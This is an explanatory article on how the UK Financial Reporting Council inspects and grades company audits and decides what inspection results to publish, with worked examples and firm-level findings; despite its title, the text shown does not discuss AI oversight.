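# How the UK grades audits and publishes inspection results on audit firms, and what this suggests for overseeing auditors of frontier AI

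## Who checks company auditors, and what do they look at?

A statutory audit is a legally required check of a company's annual accounts. An independent accountancy firm examines the accounts and gives a published opinion on them. Regulators inspect the work of these firms. In the UK the main regulator is the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which inspects the audits of listed companies, banks and insurers. Its American counterpart, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

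### The audit and the people who rely on it

Under the *Companies Act 2006*, every UK company must have its annual accounts audited unless it qualifies for an exemption. The best-known exemption is for small private companies. According to the government's guidance, *Audit exemption for private limited companies*, a company may qualify for financial years that begin on or after 6 April 2025 if it meets at least two of three limits: turnover of no more than £15 million, assets of no more than £7.5 million, and an average of 50 or fewer employees. Banks, insurers and almost all public companies need an audit whatever their size. Shareholders with at least 10% of the shares can also require an audit of a company that would otherwise be exempt.

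The directors prepare the accounts. An audit team works out where errors or fraud are most likely, tests samples of transactions rather than rechecking every entry, seeks evidence from outside the company (from its bank, for instance) and questions the directors' estimates. It records this work in the audit file. The auditor then reports to the company's members, who in most companies are its shareholders. Under the *Companies Act 2006*, the report must state whether, in the auditor's opinion, the accounts give "a true and fair view" of the company's finances and follow the applicable accounting rules. The opinion is either unqualified (often called "clean") or qualified, and the auditor must also draw attention to any serious doubt about the company's ability to stay in business. The report is public, but the file stays with the audit firm.

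The company pays for its audit. By law, shareholders set the fee by a vote or choose how it will be set, but directors set the fee of any auditor they appoint themselves, according to the *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* (2006). In large companies, the audit committee, made up of the board members who oversee the auditor, does most of the practical work. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) sets a minimum standard for these committees in *Audit Committees and the External Audit*. It expects the committee, rather than the company's executives, to run the competition for the audit, negotiate the fee and put two candidate firms to the board with a reasoned preference for one. Listed companies, banks and insurers must hold this competition every ten years and change their auditor at least every twenty. Since January 2025, companies that apply the UK Corporate Governance Code have had to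 follow the standard or explain why they do not, according to the FRC's *Audit Committees*.

Auditors are in an awkward position because their job is to doubt the figures of the organisation that chose them and pays them. The *Statutory audit services market study* (2019), by the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, described audit committees as only a partial solution to the problem that companies select their own auditors.

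Many more people depend on an audit than commission it. Shareholders use audited accounts to decide whether to buy or sell shares and whether to replace the directors. Lenders and suppliers use them to decide whether to extend credit. The Competition and Markets Authority estimated that tens of millions of people in the UK rely on audits directly or indirectly, often without knowing it, because their pensions and savings are invested in audited companies.

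Even people who read an audit report learn little about how good the audit was. A clean opinion reads much the same whether the auditors worked carefully or hardly at all, and if the accounts are honest, a careless audit reaches the same correct opinion as a thorough one. Readers cannot ask to see the audit file. The company's later fate doesn't reveal the quality of the audit either. Companies with excellent audits still go bankrupt, because an audit checks reporting and does not protect against bad business, and poorly audited companies often carry on for years. In 2013 the Competition Commission, the predecessor of the Competition and Markets Authority, listed this information gap between shareholders and audit firms among the features that harmed competition in the audit market.

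An audit committee sees more of the audit than a shareholder does, because it meets the auditor, receives the auditor's letters to management and can ask the finance director how the audit went. But it still sees the audit mainly as the client, so the FRC tells committees in its minimum standard to study regulators' published reports when they choose a firm, and to ask their existing auditor about inspectors' findings. Inspection is the only routine occasion when someone with no stake in the company or the audit firm reads the audit file.

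### The regulators and the scandals behind them

The American regime came out of the collapse of Enron, then the seventh-largest company in the United States, which went bankrupt in December 2001 after misreporting its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had failed to reveal the flawed accounting and, by one account that the Competition and Markets Authority cites, had earned more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. A court convicted the firm of destroying evidence, and the firm had already collapsed by the time the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit, made audit partners rotate, and created the PCAOB. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the American audit industry, notes in its *Statement on the Release of the Final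 Report* (2019) that the act also established independent audit committees. PCAOB inspection reports have one part on individual audits and another on the firm's quality system, and different publication rules apply to each.

Complaints continued after a new regulator began inspections. In 2011 the PCAOB's own Investor Advisory Group described the 2008 financial crisis as the first big test of the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms and concluded that they had failed it by any objective measure.

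The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has been the UK authority responsible for public oversight of statutory auditors since June 2016, when regulations implementing European Union law gave it that role. It sets standards, inspects audits, and investigates and punishes failures. Its inspectors concentrate on public interest entities (PIEs), a legal category for companies whose audits matter widely. According to the FRC's *PIE Auditor Registration Guidance* (2026), these are chiefly UK companies listed on the London Stock Exchange or another UK-regulated market, banks and building societies, and the larger insurers. The category depends on a company's listing or line of business, not its size, so a very large private retailer or builder can fall outside it. An audit firm must join a special FRC register before it can audit a PIE. The inspections, which the FRC calls Audit Quality Review (AQR),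 also cover some other audits, such as those of large companies on AIM, London's junior market. Inspectors give each audit they examine one of four grades, from good to significant improvements required.

The Competition and Markets Authority reported in 2019 that four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC (the Big Four), carried out 97% of the audits of FTSE 350 companies, roughly the 350 largest on the London market.

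The collapse of Carillion nearly led to an overhaul of British audit regulation, as Enron's had in the US. Carillion, a construction and services company with about 43,000 employees, went into liquidation in January 2018 with a pension deficit of around £500 million and some 30,000 suppliers. Its auditor was KPMG. Parliamentary inquiries found that the company had received clean audit opinions for nearly two decades, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform*. Four reviews followed. Sir John Kingman examined the FRC and recommended replacing it with a stronger regulator. The Competition and Markets Authority studied the audit market. A House of Commons committee held an inquiry into the future of audit and agreed with Kingman that the FRC had been weak and ineffective for too long. Sir Donald Brydon considered what an audit should be for.

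The government accepted much of this in a white paper of March 2021, then repeatedly delayed the legislation. In January 2026 it dropped the bill, citing cost to business, a shortage of parliamentary time and an improvement in audit quality since 2018. Investors and accountancy bodies objected. The Solicitors Journal accepts that the government has a point about improvement, since the FRC's inspections have become more demanding and its enforcement more visible, but notes that the FRC's statutory basis is unchanged. The FRC, which Kingman wanted to replace, therefore still inspects the UK's most important audits.

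The FRC rarely or never inspects most audit firms itself. It delegates the inspection of most non-PIE audits to four professional bodies, which also register and discipline auditors: the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), Chartered Accountants Ireland, and two separate institutes of chartered accountants, one for England and Wales (ICAEW) and one for Scotland (ICAS). The Financial Reporting Council (2026) counted 3,422 registered audit firms at the end of 2025, divided very unevenly among the four bodies.

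| Body | Registered audit firms, end of 2025 | Non-PIE firms visited in 2025 | Visits with one of the two lower outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAEW | 1,835 | 347 | 30% |
| ACCA | 1,043 | 264 | 27% |
| Chartered Accountants Ireland | 459 | 63 | 22% |
| ICAS | 85 | 16 | 87% |

The last column adds outcomes C (unsatisfactory, improvements required) and D (regulatory action required) on a scale from A to D. Each outcome applies to a visit to a firm, whereas an FRC grade applies to a single audit, so the two scales are not comparable. The figures are also a poor basis for ranking the bodies, which visit different firms each year and use different methods, and the ICAS percentage is based on only a handful of visits. The four bodies also visited 21 firms that do audit PIEs, to look at their other audits. The FRC checks the bodies by accompanying some of their visits and reviewing samples of their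 work, and it can take back an inspection and carry it out itself.

### One audit's file and the firm's quality system

Inspectors can examine the files of individual audits and the firm's quality system, meaning its own arrangements for producing sound audits. The quality system is called a "system of quality management" in the UK and a "system of quality control" in the US.

According to the Financial Reporting Council's *Audit Quality Review (overview)* (2023), inspectors select certain areas of an audit and ask whether the team gathered enough evidence there and made appropriate judgments. They do not work through the whole audit with a checklist. For example, if a chain of cafés reported £30 million in the bank and the audit team copied the figure from the company's own records without asking the bank to confirm it, an inspector would fault the file for having no outside evidence for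 one of the most important numbers in the accounts. In a real case, the café chain Patisserie Valerie collapsed after the discovery of £94 million in fictitious cash balances and undisclosed overdrafts, and investigators later found that its auditors had missed basic inconsistencies.

The fault would be there even if the £30 million were really in the bank, because inspectors judge the auditor's work, not whether the accounts are right. The FRC says its worst grade does not necessarily mean that the auditor gave the wrong opinion or that the accounts were misleading. This matters for publication, because a reader who sees a bad grade beside a company's name may well assume that the opinion or the accounts were wrong.

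A firm's quality system can be faulty even if every audit file looks good. For example, a firm might keep no reliable record of which staff own shares in the companies it audits. Perhaps nobody on its audit teams owns any, but the firm cannot tell whether its teams are independent, and sooner or later one of them will not be. The UK standard on quality systems, ISQM (UK) 1, covers how firms check independence, assess their own risks, decide whether to accept or keep clients, supervise audits, and find and fix their own mistakes.

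Faults in individual audits are loosely connected to faults in a firm's quality system. When the professional bodies looked into why audits by the firms they inspect went wrong in 2025, they mostly found shortages of staff and skills, patchy technical knowledge and auditors who had grown too familiar with long-standing clients, rather than deliberate rule-breaking. A good quality system is supposed to catch these problems, but the Financial Reporting Council reports that smaller firms in particular have struggled to adapt the standard for such systems to their own circumstances. Still, a team can ignore its firm's excellent procedures, and a conscientious partner can do good work at a firm with poor ones. Inspecting files gives direct evidence about a few audits, while examining the system gives indirect evidence about all of a firm's audits, the great majority of which are never inspected.

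### Four kinds of information

After an inspection, the regulator holds several kinds of information and can make a separate decision about each. The table uses an imaginary audit firm, Firm X, and an imaginary company it audits, Company Y.

| Kind of information | Example |
|---|---|
| The fact of an inspection | Inspectors examined Firm X's audit of Company Y. |
| The findings on that audit | Firm X's team did not test the value of Company Y's stock. |
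| The firm's results added up | 14 of the 20 Firm X audits that inspectors examined received one of the two better grades. |
| The faults in the firm's quality system | Firm X cannot tell which of its staff hold shares in the companies it audits. |

The fact that an audit was inspected is the least informative of these, and it is easy to misread. Inspectors choose audits partly by risk and partly to cover large companies in rotation, so an inspection isn't necessarily a sign of concern. Shareholders would most like to have the findings on their own company's audit, but those findings can also do the most damage to a company whose accounts are sound. A firm's total helps an audit committee choose between firms, but doesn't show how well any one team performed. Faults in a firm's quality system come closest to showing why its audits go wrong and whether the next ones are likely to.

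The FRC keeps its reports on individual audits confidential, but it sends each one to the audit firm and to the chair of the company's audit committee so that the people who oversee the auditor can act on the findings.

A firm's published total can sometimes reveal the results of individual audits. It conceals them only when inspectors have examined enough audits and the results vary. If inspectors examine a single audit at a small firm, the total is that audit's result, and anyone who knows which company's audit they chose also knows the result. This can happen with larger numbers too. If a regulator names five companies whose audits were inspected at one firm and reports that none of the five audits received either of the two better grades, readers know that each company's audit received a lower grade.

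## How does the FRC inspect and grade an audit?

Each FRC inspection covers one completed audit, and a firm's total adds up the results of its separate inspections. The FRC chooses a firm and one of its audits to inspect, then grades the audit, lists what the firm should put right and, in some cases, takes enforcement action. In the 2025/26 cycle, inspectors reviewed audits of accounts for financial years ending between June 2024 and May 2025, with one older exception.

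### Choosing the firm, the audit and the inspectors

Article 26 of *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which the UK kept in amended form when it left the EU, requires the FRC to inspect firms that audit PIEs at least every three years. The interval can be up to six years if all of a firm's PIE clients would count as small or medium-sized companies but for their PIE status. The FRC inspects audits at each of the twelve largest firms every year, according to its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). In 2025/26 it inspected 116 audits, 103 of them at six firms: 19 or 20 at each of the Big Four, 14 at BDO and 10 at Forvis Mazars. The remaining 13 were at other firms.

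When the FRC chooses which of a firm's audits to inspect, it considers how important the company is to the market, how risky it considers the company and whether the company is in a priority sector. In the FRC's *KPMG Audit Quality Inspection Report Jul 2020* (2020), an audit counted as higher-risk if the company worked in a risky sector or region, was in financial difficulty or had figures that depended heavily on estimates, or if the auditor had noticed weak governance or controls. The choice of audits can affect the grades. In 2019/20, 40% of the higher-risk audits needed more than limited improvements, compared with 27% of the others.

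In 2025/26 the FRC added a sample of lower-risk audits that its usual criteria would not have selected, to get a more representative picture of the portfolios of the six largest firms. It found no significant difference in quality between the higher-risk and lower-risk audits. This is one year's result, so it doesn't settle whether risk-based selection usually makes firms look worse than they are.

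Inspectors need audit experience, which most people gain at an audit firm, so the law includes rules to keep inspectors away from firms they have reason to favour. Article 26 bars practising auditors, and anyone who works for an audit firm or has ties to one, from acting as inspectors. A former partner or employee must wait at least three years after leaving a firm before inspecting it, and every inspector must declare that they have no conflict of interest with the firm they are inspecting.

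The three-year gap applies only to the inspector's old firm, so someone who left KPMG last year may inspect Deloitte. Article 26 sets no waiting period for an inspector who leaves the FRC to join a firm. If the FRC is short of inspectors, it can hire outside experts for particular inspections. These experts must meet the same conditions as inspectors, but the article's definition of experts includes practising auditors, which is hard to reconcile with the ban on practising auditors as inspectors.

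### From the file to the report

Inspectors read only part of the audit file. On every audit in 2025/26 they looked at the team's risk assessment, its planning and what it told the audit committee. They then picked the areas that mattered most to the company's accounts and carried the greatest risk. The areas they picked most often were revenue, impairment, oversight of other auditors working on parts of a large group, journals (entries staff make directly in the ledgers), valuations, and provisions such as a bank's allowance for loans that may go bad.

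Impairment, the writing-down of an asset that is no longer worth what the books show, gives auditors the most trouble. In 2025/26 the FRC recorded 11 key findings and 17 lesser ones on impairment. It had findings in 49% of the inspections that covered impairment, compared with 24% for revenue. The value of a factory or a brand often depends on the directors' forecasts of the cash it will bring in, so an auditor can't look up the right answer and has to challenge the directors' assumptions. Inspectors check whether the file shows that the audit team did this and what evidence it used.

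By law, inspectors must discuss their findings with the engagement partner, who leads the audit, and other senior members of the team before the FRC finalises its report. The most serious findings, called "key findings", concern the evidence the team gathered, an important judgment it made or another important matter. "Other findings" are less serious but still call for specific action on future audits. Inspectors tell the firm about smaller matters separately and leave them out of the report.

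The firm and the chair of the audit committee receive a confidential report covering the scope of the inspection, the findings, the firm's proposed response and any good practice the inspectors noticed, according to the FRC's *Audit Quality Review*, a collection of anonymised key findings. The FRC also offers the chair a call to discuss the report.

### The four grades

The Financial Reporting Council defines the grades as follows. The last column shows which findings lead to each grade.

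| Grade | FRC's definition | Findings in the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Good | "We identified no areas for improvement of sufficient significance to include in our report." | None |
| 2: Limited improvements required | "We identified one or more areas for improvement of limited significance." | Other findings only, however many |
| 3: Improvements required | "We identified one or more key findings requiring more substantive improvements." | At least one key finding |
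| 4: Significant improvements required | "Significant concerns in one or more areas" about evidence, key judgments or another substantive matter, such as the auditor's independence | At least one key finding, of greater severity |

The most serious finding determines an audit's grade. Good work elsewhere in the file therefore cannot make up for one key finding, and lesser findings alone cannot lower the grade below 2, however many there are.

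Suppose Firm X audits Company Y, a listed furniture retailer with a profit of £20 million. Company Y once bought a rival chain, and its accounts still show £60 million of goodwill, the amount it paid beyond the value of the chain's identifiable assets. The directors say the goodwill has kept its value because they expect the chain's sales to grow by 8% a year. FRC inspectors read Firm X's work on goodwill, revenue and stock.

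In the first variant, the team tested the 8% forecast thoroughly, using past sales, market data and a valuation specialist. The inspectors still find five smaller weaknesses. For example, the team did not explain how it chose one sample of invoices, and it did not follow up a small stock difference at one warehouse. Firm X should improve on all five next year, but none is a key finding, so the audit gets grade 2. It would also get grade 2 with ten such findings, but grade 1 with none.

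Now suppose the work on revenue and stock is faultless. The team checked the forecast against the chain's past sales but sought no outside evidence for the growth the forecast assumed in later years, although that growth mattered a good deal to the valuation. The inspectors treat this as a key finding, so the audit gets grade 3 even though it has one finding instead of five.

In the last variant, the audit work on revenue and stock is again faultless, but the team copied the directors' forecast into the file without testing it. The chain's sales had not grown for three years. If they grew by 2% a year instead of the forecast 8%, the goodwill would be worth £25 million, and the £35 million write-down would turn Company Y's profit into a £15 million loss. There is still only one key finding, but the team had almost no evidence for a figure that determines whether the company made a profit.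 The inspectors would probably give this audit grade 4, but this isn't certain because the step from 3 to 4 depends on severity and the FRC's definitions give no threshold for it.

The distinction between a key finding and an "other finding" matters even more, because it separates grade 2 from grade 3. A firm's headline rate, the share of its inspected audits with grade 1 or 2, therefore depends on how inspectors make that distinction. The FRC says inspectors judge the significance of findings individually and collectively. This may allow them to treat several related weaknesses as one key finding, though the FRC does not say so explicitly.

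A grade 4 does not mean that the audit opinion or the accounts were wrong. Company Y's audit would deserve its grade 4 even if the rival chain's sales did grow by 8% a year. Inspectors do sometimes find an error, though. In one BDO audit in the 2025/26 cycle, the team had done too little work on the value of a parent company's investments and missed a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to readers of the accounts. A grade 1 also covers only the areas that the inspectors read.

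### What happens after a poor grade

The firm must propose an action for every finding in the report, whatever the grade. After a grade 3 or 4, the FRC considers enforcement and may also require the firm to take remedial action or reassess whether its audit opinion still holds. In 2020 its staff referred every grade 4 audit, and some grade 3 audits, to an official called the Case Examiner. They had referred 28 audits over three inspection cycles.

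The FRC (2026) announced a revised procedure, which replaced that arrangement on 1 July 2026. Under the FRC's *Audit Enforcement Procedure* (2026), a senior official called the Designated Officer decides whether to open an enquiry and can demand documents from the audit firm and, if the audit is of a PIE, from the company. If the enquiry raises the question of whether the auditor broke the rules, the Designated Officer can refer the case to the FRC's board, which usually leaves the decision to its Conduct Committee of non-executive directors. If the committee finds reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, it considers the public interest and either drops the case or chooses one of the routes set out in the FRC's *Our Approach to Audit Enforcement* (2026).

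| Route | What happens | Can it end in a sanction? |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive Engagement | The FRC and the firm privately agree on remedies. | No |
| Published Constructive Engagement | They agree on remedies, and the FRC records the case on its website and usually recovers its costs. | No |
| Accelerated Procedure | The FRC's lawyers propose breaches and sanctions from evidence it already holds. | Yes |
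| Investigation | Lawyers and forensic accountants gather new evidence. | Yes |

In June, the FRC (2026) explained that it wanted more options than a full investigation or a private agreement. One such option, the Accelerated Procedure, gives inspections more legal weight because it may well use an inspection report as evidence. Some respondents to the FRC's consultation warned that this evidence would have to be strong, since nobody would be looking for further breaches. In its *Consultation Feedback and Decision Statement* (2026), the FRC accepted that it must check carefully whether the material is sufficient. A firm can reject the proposed findings, which will probably lead to an investigation.

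Most poor grades do not end in a sanction. In the last two inspection cycles alone, about 50 audits received grade 3 or 4. Between April 2023 and June 2026, the FRC opened 17 investigations and 31 constructive engagements, some of which did not start with an inspection.

The Designated Officer cannot be a practising auditor or have worked for any audit firm in the previous three years, which is stricter than the rule for inspectors. But the role ordinarily goes to the FRC's Executive Director of Supervision, who also oversees inspections, so the same person may oversee an inspection and decide whether to take it further. Before the change, the law firm DAC Beachcroft called the process opaque and had the strong impression that the Conduct Committee usually accepted the recommendations it received. If that continues, the Designated Officer's recommendation will matter a great deal.

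### Inspecting the quality system

The FRC also inspects each firm's quality system against ISQM (UK) 1, which has eight components. The standard requires a firm to set quality objectives for its audits and evaluate once a year whether the whole system works.

Inspectors examine only some components in depth each year. In 2025/26 they looked at leadership and culture at the six largest firms but not at the next six. They looked at how the next six decide whether to accept a client, but not at the six largest, where they had already done a lot of work on client acceptance. Firms outside the largest twelve have their quality systems inspected once every six years. By law, a firm must carry out the FRC's recommendations on its quality system within twelve months.

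The inspection produces findings but no grade. The FRC does not form its own opinion on whether a firm's annual evaluation is correct, but it tells the firm where the evidence does not fully support the evaluation. At BDO, for example, inspectors found that the firm had not properly justified its view that the faults in its system were not widespread. They also used audit files to check whether BDO's remedies worked. BDO had made specific changes to improve eleven audits that the FRC inspected, but four still required improvement. The firm had also been slow to work out the causes of its mistakes, sometimes finishing only after the next year's audit.

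### The change of approach in 2026

In April 2026 the FRC began to give more weight to firms' quality systems and less to individual audit files. In *An evolved audit supervision approach* (2026), it said it would set a basic level of supervision for each firm, based on the firm's size and importance to the market, and then add more where it sees greater risk. Firms that consistently do good audits will have fewer graded inspections. If the FRC has confidence in a firm's quality system, it will also concentrate its checks on changes to that system. The first year is a trial period for the twelve largest firms, and the FRC plans further changes for 2027/28.

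The FRC has also dropped its aim, adopted after a recommendation by the Competition and Markets Authority, of inspecting the audits of FTSE 350 companies over a five-year period. Shareholders can therefore no longer expect the FRC to inspect a large listed company's audit about twice between one tender for the job and the next.

Some ungraded inspections will replace graded ones. Inspectors will go back to audits with known problems, study one topic across several files and, in a pilot, check whether a firm's own internal reviews are reliable. The number of graded inspections will not fall at every firm. For BDO, the FRC plans more than its basic level, along with four ungraded follow-ups.

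The FRC gives several reasons for the change. It says that audit quality has improved since 2018, when it stepped up supervision after a series of corporate failures, and that the audit market has changed since then. In its view, good audits come from good systems, and inspecting finished audits is not enough to produce them. It also wants regulation to be proportionate and to support economic growth. The FRC says it is directing its effort where it matters most, not reducing it.

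Responses to the FRC's discussion paper were divided. Smaller firms warned that the burden could shift to them if the largest firms were inspected less. People who use audits stressed the value of an independent look at the files, while the professional bodies wanted less emphasis on grades and more on culture and learning. Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, pointed out that the change came only weeks after the government abandoned its audit reforms.

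The FRC's evidence gives some support to the doubters. In July 2026 it reported that better quality systems at the largest firms were not yet leading to consistently good audits. Smaller PIE audit firms will also have less extensive inspections, although only six of the 13 audits (46%) that the FRC inspected outside the six largest firms in 2025/26 received grade 1 or 2. That is a small sample, and the FRC is pairing lighter supervision of smaller firms with help on their quality systems. But if a firm's system looks better on paper than its audits are in practice, the FRC will have fewer graded audits that could reveal the problem.

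## What does the FRC publish, and what does it keep confidential?

The FRC publishes the names of the companies whose audits it has inspected, the inspection results of the largest audit firms and the main faults in those firms' quality systems. It keeps its report on each audit, and the audit's grade, confidential. A shareholder in a bank can therefore find out that inspectors examined the bank's audit, and that 18 of the 20 audits they examined at the same firm received grade 1 or 2, but not whether the bank's audit was one of the 18.

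The FRC also publishes more about large audit firms than about small ones. In its July 2026 review, the FRC divided the firms that audit PIEs into three groups. The six largest carry out 78% of PIE audits and earn 95% of the fees. The next six carry out 16%, and the other 24 carry out 7%.

| Kind of information | Six largest firms | Next six firms | 24 other firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact of an inspection | Public | Public | Public |
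| The findings and grade of a named audit | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| The firm's results added up | Public for each firm | Public as a total for all six, with a short comment on each firm | Public only within a total for all firms outside the largest six |
| The faults in the firm's quality system | Main findings public | Summary public, details confidential | General remarks about the group |

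### What the law requires

Article 28 of *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* sets the legal minimum for publication. Each year the FRC must publish a work programme, a report on its activities and a report on the overall results of its inspections. The report on results must cover the FRC's recommendations, the follow-up and any sanctions. The FRC must also publish "aggregated information" on what its inspectors found and concluded. Article 28 does not define "aggregated", so one total for the whole country might be enough. In that case, the FRC goes further than the law requires when it publishes results for individual firms.

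The EU's version of the article has one more sentence, which Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Article 28 Transparency of competent authorities* reproduces: "Member States may require the publication of those findings and conclusions on individual inspections." The UK deleted this sentence from its own version when it left the EU, effective 31 December 2020.

The deletion was probably tidying up rather than a decision against publication, because the sentence gave permission to EU member states and the UK was no longer one. Parliament can still require the FRC to publish individual findings. The deletion changed nothing in practice, since the FRC already kept individual reports confidential.

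Article 26(8) gives firms twelve months to fix faults in their quality systems and lets the FRC set any reasonable period for other recommendations. The FRC does not have to wait for the fixes before publishing the faults. In July 2026 it published faults in BDO's quality system that BDO was still working to fix. American law also gives firms twelve months, but the criticism stays confidential if the firm fixes the faults in time.

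### Individual audits

The FRC lists the audits it has inspected on its website and adds newly completed inspections every quarter. In 2014 the public did not yet know whether the FRC had inspected a particular audit. By January 2019 the FRC was naming the companies whose audits it had reviewed in 2018/19 (FRC, *Names of audit reviews published*, 2019).

The list contains no grades, but a shareholder who finds a company on it knows to ask the audit committee what the inspectors found. Companies' annual reports name their auditors, so readers can also work out which firm carried out each audit on the list and use that firm's published results to estimate roughly how likely the audit was to get a poor grade. Seven of the 14 BDO audits inspected in 2025/26 fell short of the two better grades, so as far as an outsider can tell, each of those 14 companies had an even chance of a poor grade. At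 Deloitte and EY, where two audits in 20 fell short, the chance was one in ten.

The FRC publishes some of its findings on individual audits without naming the company. For each of the six largest firms, it describes the key findings and any lesser findings that came up on several audits. At BDO, for example, one audit team did too little work on an employee leasing arrangement and the resulting changes to the company's stock figures. At Deloitte, one team did not properly challenge a company's judgment about how to treat certain subsidiaries in its group accounts.

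Leaving out the company's name usually hides its identity, but some findings are distinctive. One EY team failed to notice that a company's dividend was unlawful. The company had not first prepared and filed the required interim accounts. Listed companies that discover an unlawful dividend often tell their shareholders and ask them to approve a correction. If this company was listed, someone might be able to identify it by searching company announcements.

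### Firm results and quality systems

For each of the six largest firms, the FRC publishes five years of results in three bands: grades 1 and 2 together, grade 3, and grade 4. In 2025/26 the share of audits graded 1 or 2 was 50% at BDO, 70% at Forvis Mazars, 90% at Deloitte and EY, and at least 89% at KPMG and PwC. Because the FRC combines these two grades, readers cannot tell how many of those audits were good and how many needed limited improvements.

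The FRC combines three years of results for the next six firms instead of publishing a headline rate for each. Half of the 24 audits in the total received grade 3 or 4. The FRC says it inspects too few audits at these firms for one year's results to mean much. Combining the results also hides the grades of individual audits.

Even so, readers can tell the stronger firms from the weaker ones. In its comments on each firm, the FRC describes the results at Grant Thornton, RSM and Johnston Carmichael as positive or largely positive, and those at Crowe, MHA and PKF Littlejohn as below the required standard.

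The FRC publishes much less about the other 24 firms. It inspected only five of their audits in 2025/26, and it published the results only in a figure that also covers the next six firms. A separate result for each firm would usually reveal the grade of a single audit, but without one, shareholders in a small listed company get almost no information from the FRC about their own auditor.

Since 2025 the FRC has also published Audit Firm Metrics, figures that firms provide voluntarily on matters such as staff workload, staff turnover, training, and how much time partners spend on audits. They are mainly for audit committees choosing or reviewing an auditor. The FRC warns that no single figure is enough to judge a firm's audits.

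For the six largest firms, the FRC describes the most significant faults it found in each firm's quality system. In July 2026 it reported faults in four areas at BDO, three at Forvis Mazars, one each at Deloitte, EY and PwC, and none at KPMG. These counts are not a score, because one area can contain several faults and a single fault can be serious.

Firms also publish their own verdicts on their quality systems in the transparency reports that the law requires them to produce each year. Under ISQM (UK) 1, a firm can reach one of three conclusions:

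- The system gives reasonable assurance that it is meeting its objectives, as Deloitte, Grant Thornton and RSM concluded.
- It does so except for faults that are severe but not pervasive, meaning that they are serious but do not affect the system as a whole. BDO, EY, Crowe, Johnston Carmichael and PKF Littlejohn reached this conclusion.
- It does not give that assurance, as MHA concluded about its own system in March 2025.

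The FRC repeats these verdicts in its review without endorsing them.

The FRC currently gives the details of its quality-system findings at the next six firms only to the firm concerned. The public gets a summary, which can be out of date. In July 2026 the FRC reported numerous findings on how MHA assesses risks, monitors its work and corrects mistakes, but it had inspected the system as it stood in December 2023. Its inspection of the system as of March 2025 was still under way. MHA's own verdict on its system was more recent than anything the FRC had published from its inspections, and harsher.

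### Action plans and registration conditions

The FRC gives firms detailed action plans privately, and its supervisors do much of their work with firms in private. It also does not publish most of the conditions it attaches to firms' registration as PIE auditors. Firms can also agree to undertakings, which are commitments negotiated with the FRC. The FRC publishes the number of firms with conditions or undertakings, but it decides case by case whether to publish the details.

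In its July 2026 review, the FRC described one case without naming the firm. It had required the firm to draw up a plan for improving its audits and to report on its progress. When the firm's systems improved, the FRC replaced these conditions with undertakings for a year.

An audit committee thinking of hiring this firm would have wanted to know about the conditions while they were in force. It could have asked the firm, but only if it knew that such conditions exist. The argument for secrecy is that clients might leave a firm that was fixing its problems. This matters to the FRC because it wants more firms to be able to compete with the Big Four for PIE audits. The disadvantage is that companies may hire a firm without knowing that its regulator has doubts about it.

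The FRC has also temporarily stopped asking smaller firms for most progress reports on their conditions and undertakings if they join a programme to improve their quality systems. Thirteen firms had joined by July 2026. The pause gives them time to work on their systems, but the FRC receives less regular information on firms that had given it reason for concern, and the public cannot see which firms these are.

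### From separate reports to one annual review

The FRC has reported on named firms since at least 2012. It published individual reports on the major firms from 2012 to 2025, and a separate report on the smaller PIE audit firms from 2022 to 2024, according to its *Audit Supervision Reports*. In July 2026 it combined its findings on the whole market and on individual firms in one annual review, with an appendix for each of the six largest firms.

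The appendices follow the same order, which makes firms easy to compare. The FRC says the review is not intended for comparing firms directly, but it also suggests that audit committees may find it useful when they put an audit out to tender, which requires comparing firms. In its *Ernst & Young LLP Audit Quality Inspection and Supervision Report 2024* (2024), the FRC had already encouraged committees to use its findings when appointing a new auditor. The warning against direct comparison makes more sense as advice not to rank firms by small differences in their headline rates.

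The published results will soon cover fewer graded audits at some firms. In the next cycle, the FRC plans 17 graded inspections at Deloitte and 16 at EY, down from 20 at each, and nine at Forvis Mazars, down from ten. It will also do one ungraded follow-up at each of the three firms.

### What the FRC published about EY

EY's appendix in the July 2026 review shows how the published information fits together, because EY had good inspection results but two severe faults in its quality system. The appendix has five parts: the FRC's overall assessment, the FRC's findings on the quality system, the inspection results, EY's own assessments, and EY's response.

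The FRC describes EY's quality system as mature and well established, and the firm's inspection results as consistently strong. But it also says that when EY evaluated the system in June 2025, the firm had found two severe faults and had not yet fixed them.

One fault concerned partner rotation. Audit partners must leave a client after a set number of years so that they do not become too close to it. US rules require the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to leave after five years and stay away for another five, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025). The FRC's Ethical Standard sets the UK limits. In its annual transparency report, EY (2025) said its procedures had neither prevented nor detected a breach of these limits on one audit. The problem was how EY had classified a partner's roles over their years on the audit.

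The other fault was in how EY handled a whistleblowing report made through its ethics hotline. EY did not recognise at first how serious the report was, and its investigation then reached the wrong conclusion. EY said it would introduce a system for identifying the most serious reports and appoint senior, independent partners to lead or support the investigations into them. Inspectors who read only audit files could easily have missed this fault, because a hotline report and the investigation into it need not appear in those files.

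EY discovered these faults itself. The FRC's published finding on EY's quality system is that EY did not explain them well enough in its transparency report. In the FRC's view, EY should have said more about how the faults arose and disclosed that it was still working out which individuals were responsible.

The FRC's appendix gives some of the missing detail. On one of the 20 EY audits it inspected, the lead partner had exceeded the time limit. The partner had previously been the audit's quality reviewer, a role that also counts towards the limit, and had taken part in a half-year review. EY discovered this the year after the audit. But the FRC does not describe the hotline report or explain why EY's investigation reached the wrong conclusion.

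The FRC reported three key findings, on the rotation breach, EY's revenue testing and the unlawful dividend. Two of the 20 audits received grade 3, and none received grade 4. Every key finding puts an audit in grade 3 or 4, so one of those two audits must have had more than one. Readers can work this out, but they cannot tell which findings came from the same audit.

In its response, EY says it hired outside lawyers in the UK and the US to investigate and has carried out its improvement plans. The FRC says it will keep checking whether these measures work. The FRC's July 2026 review does not name the company whose audit was affected.

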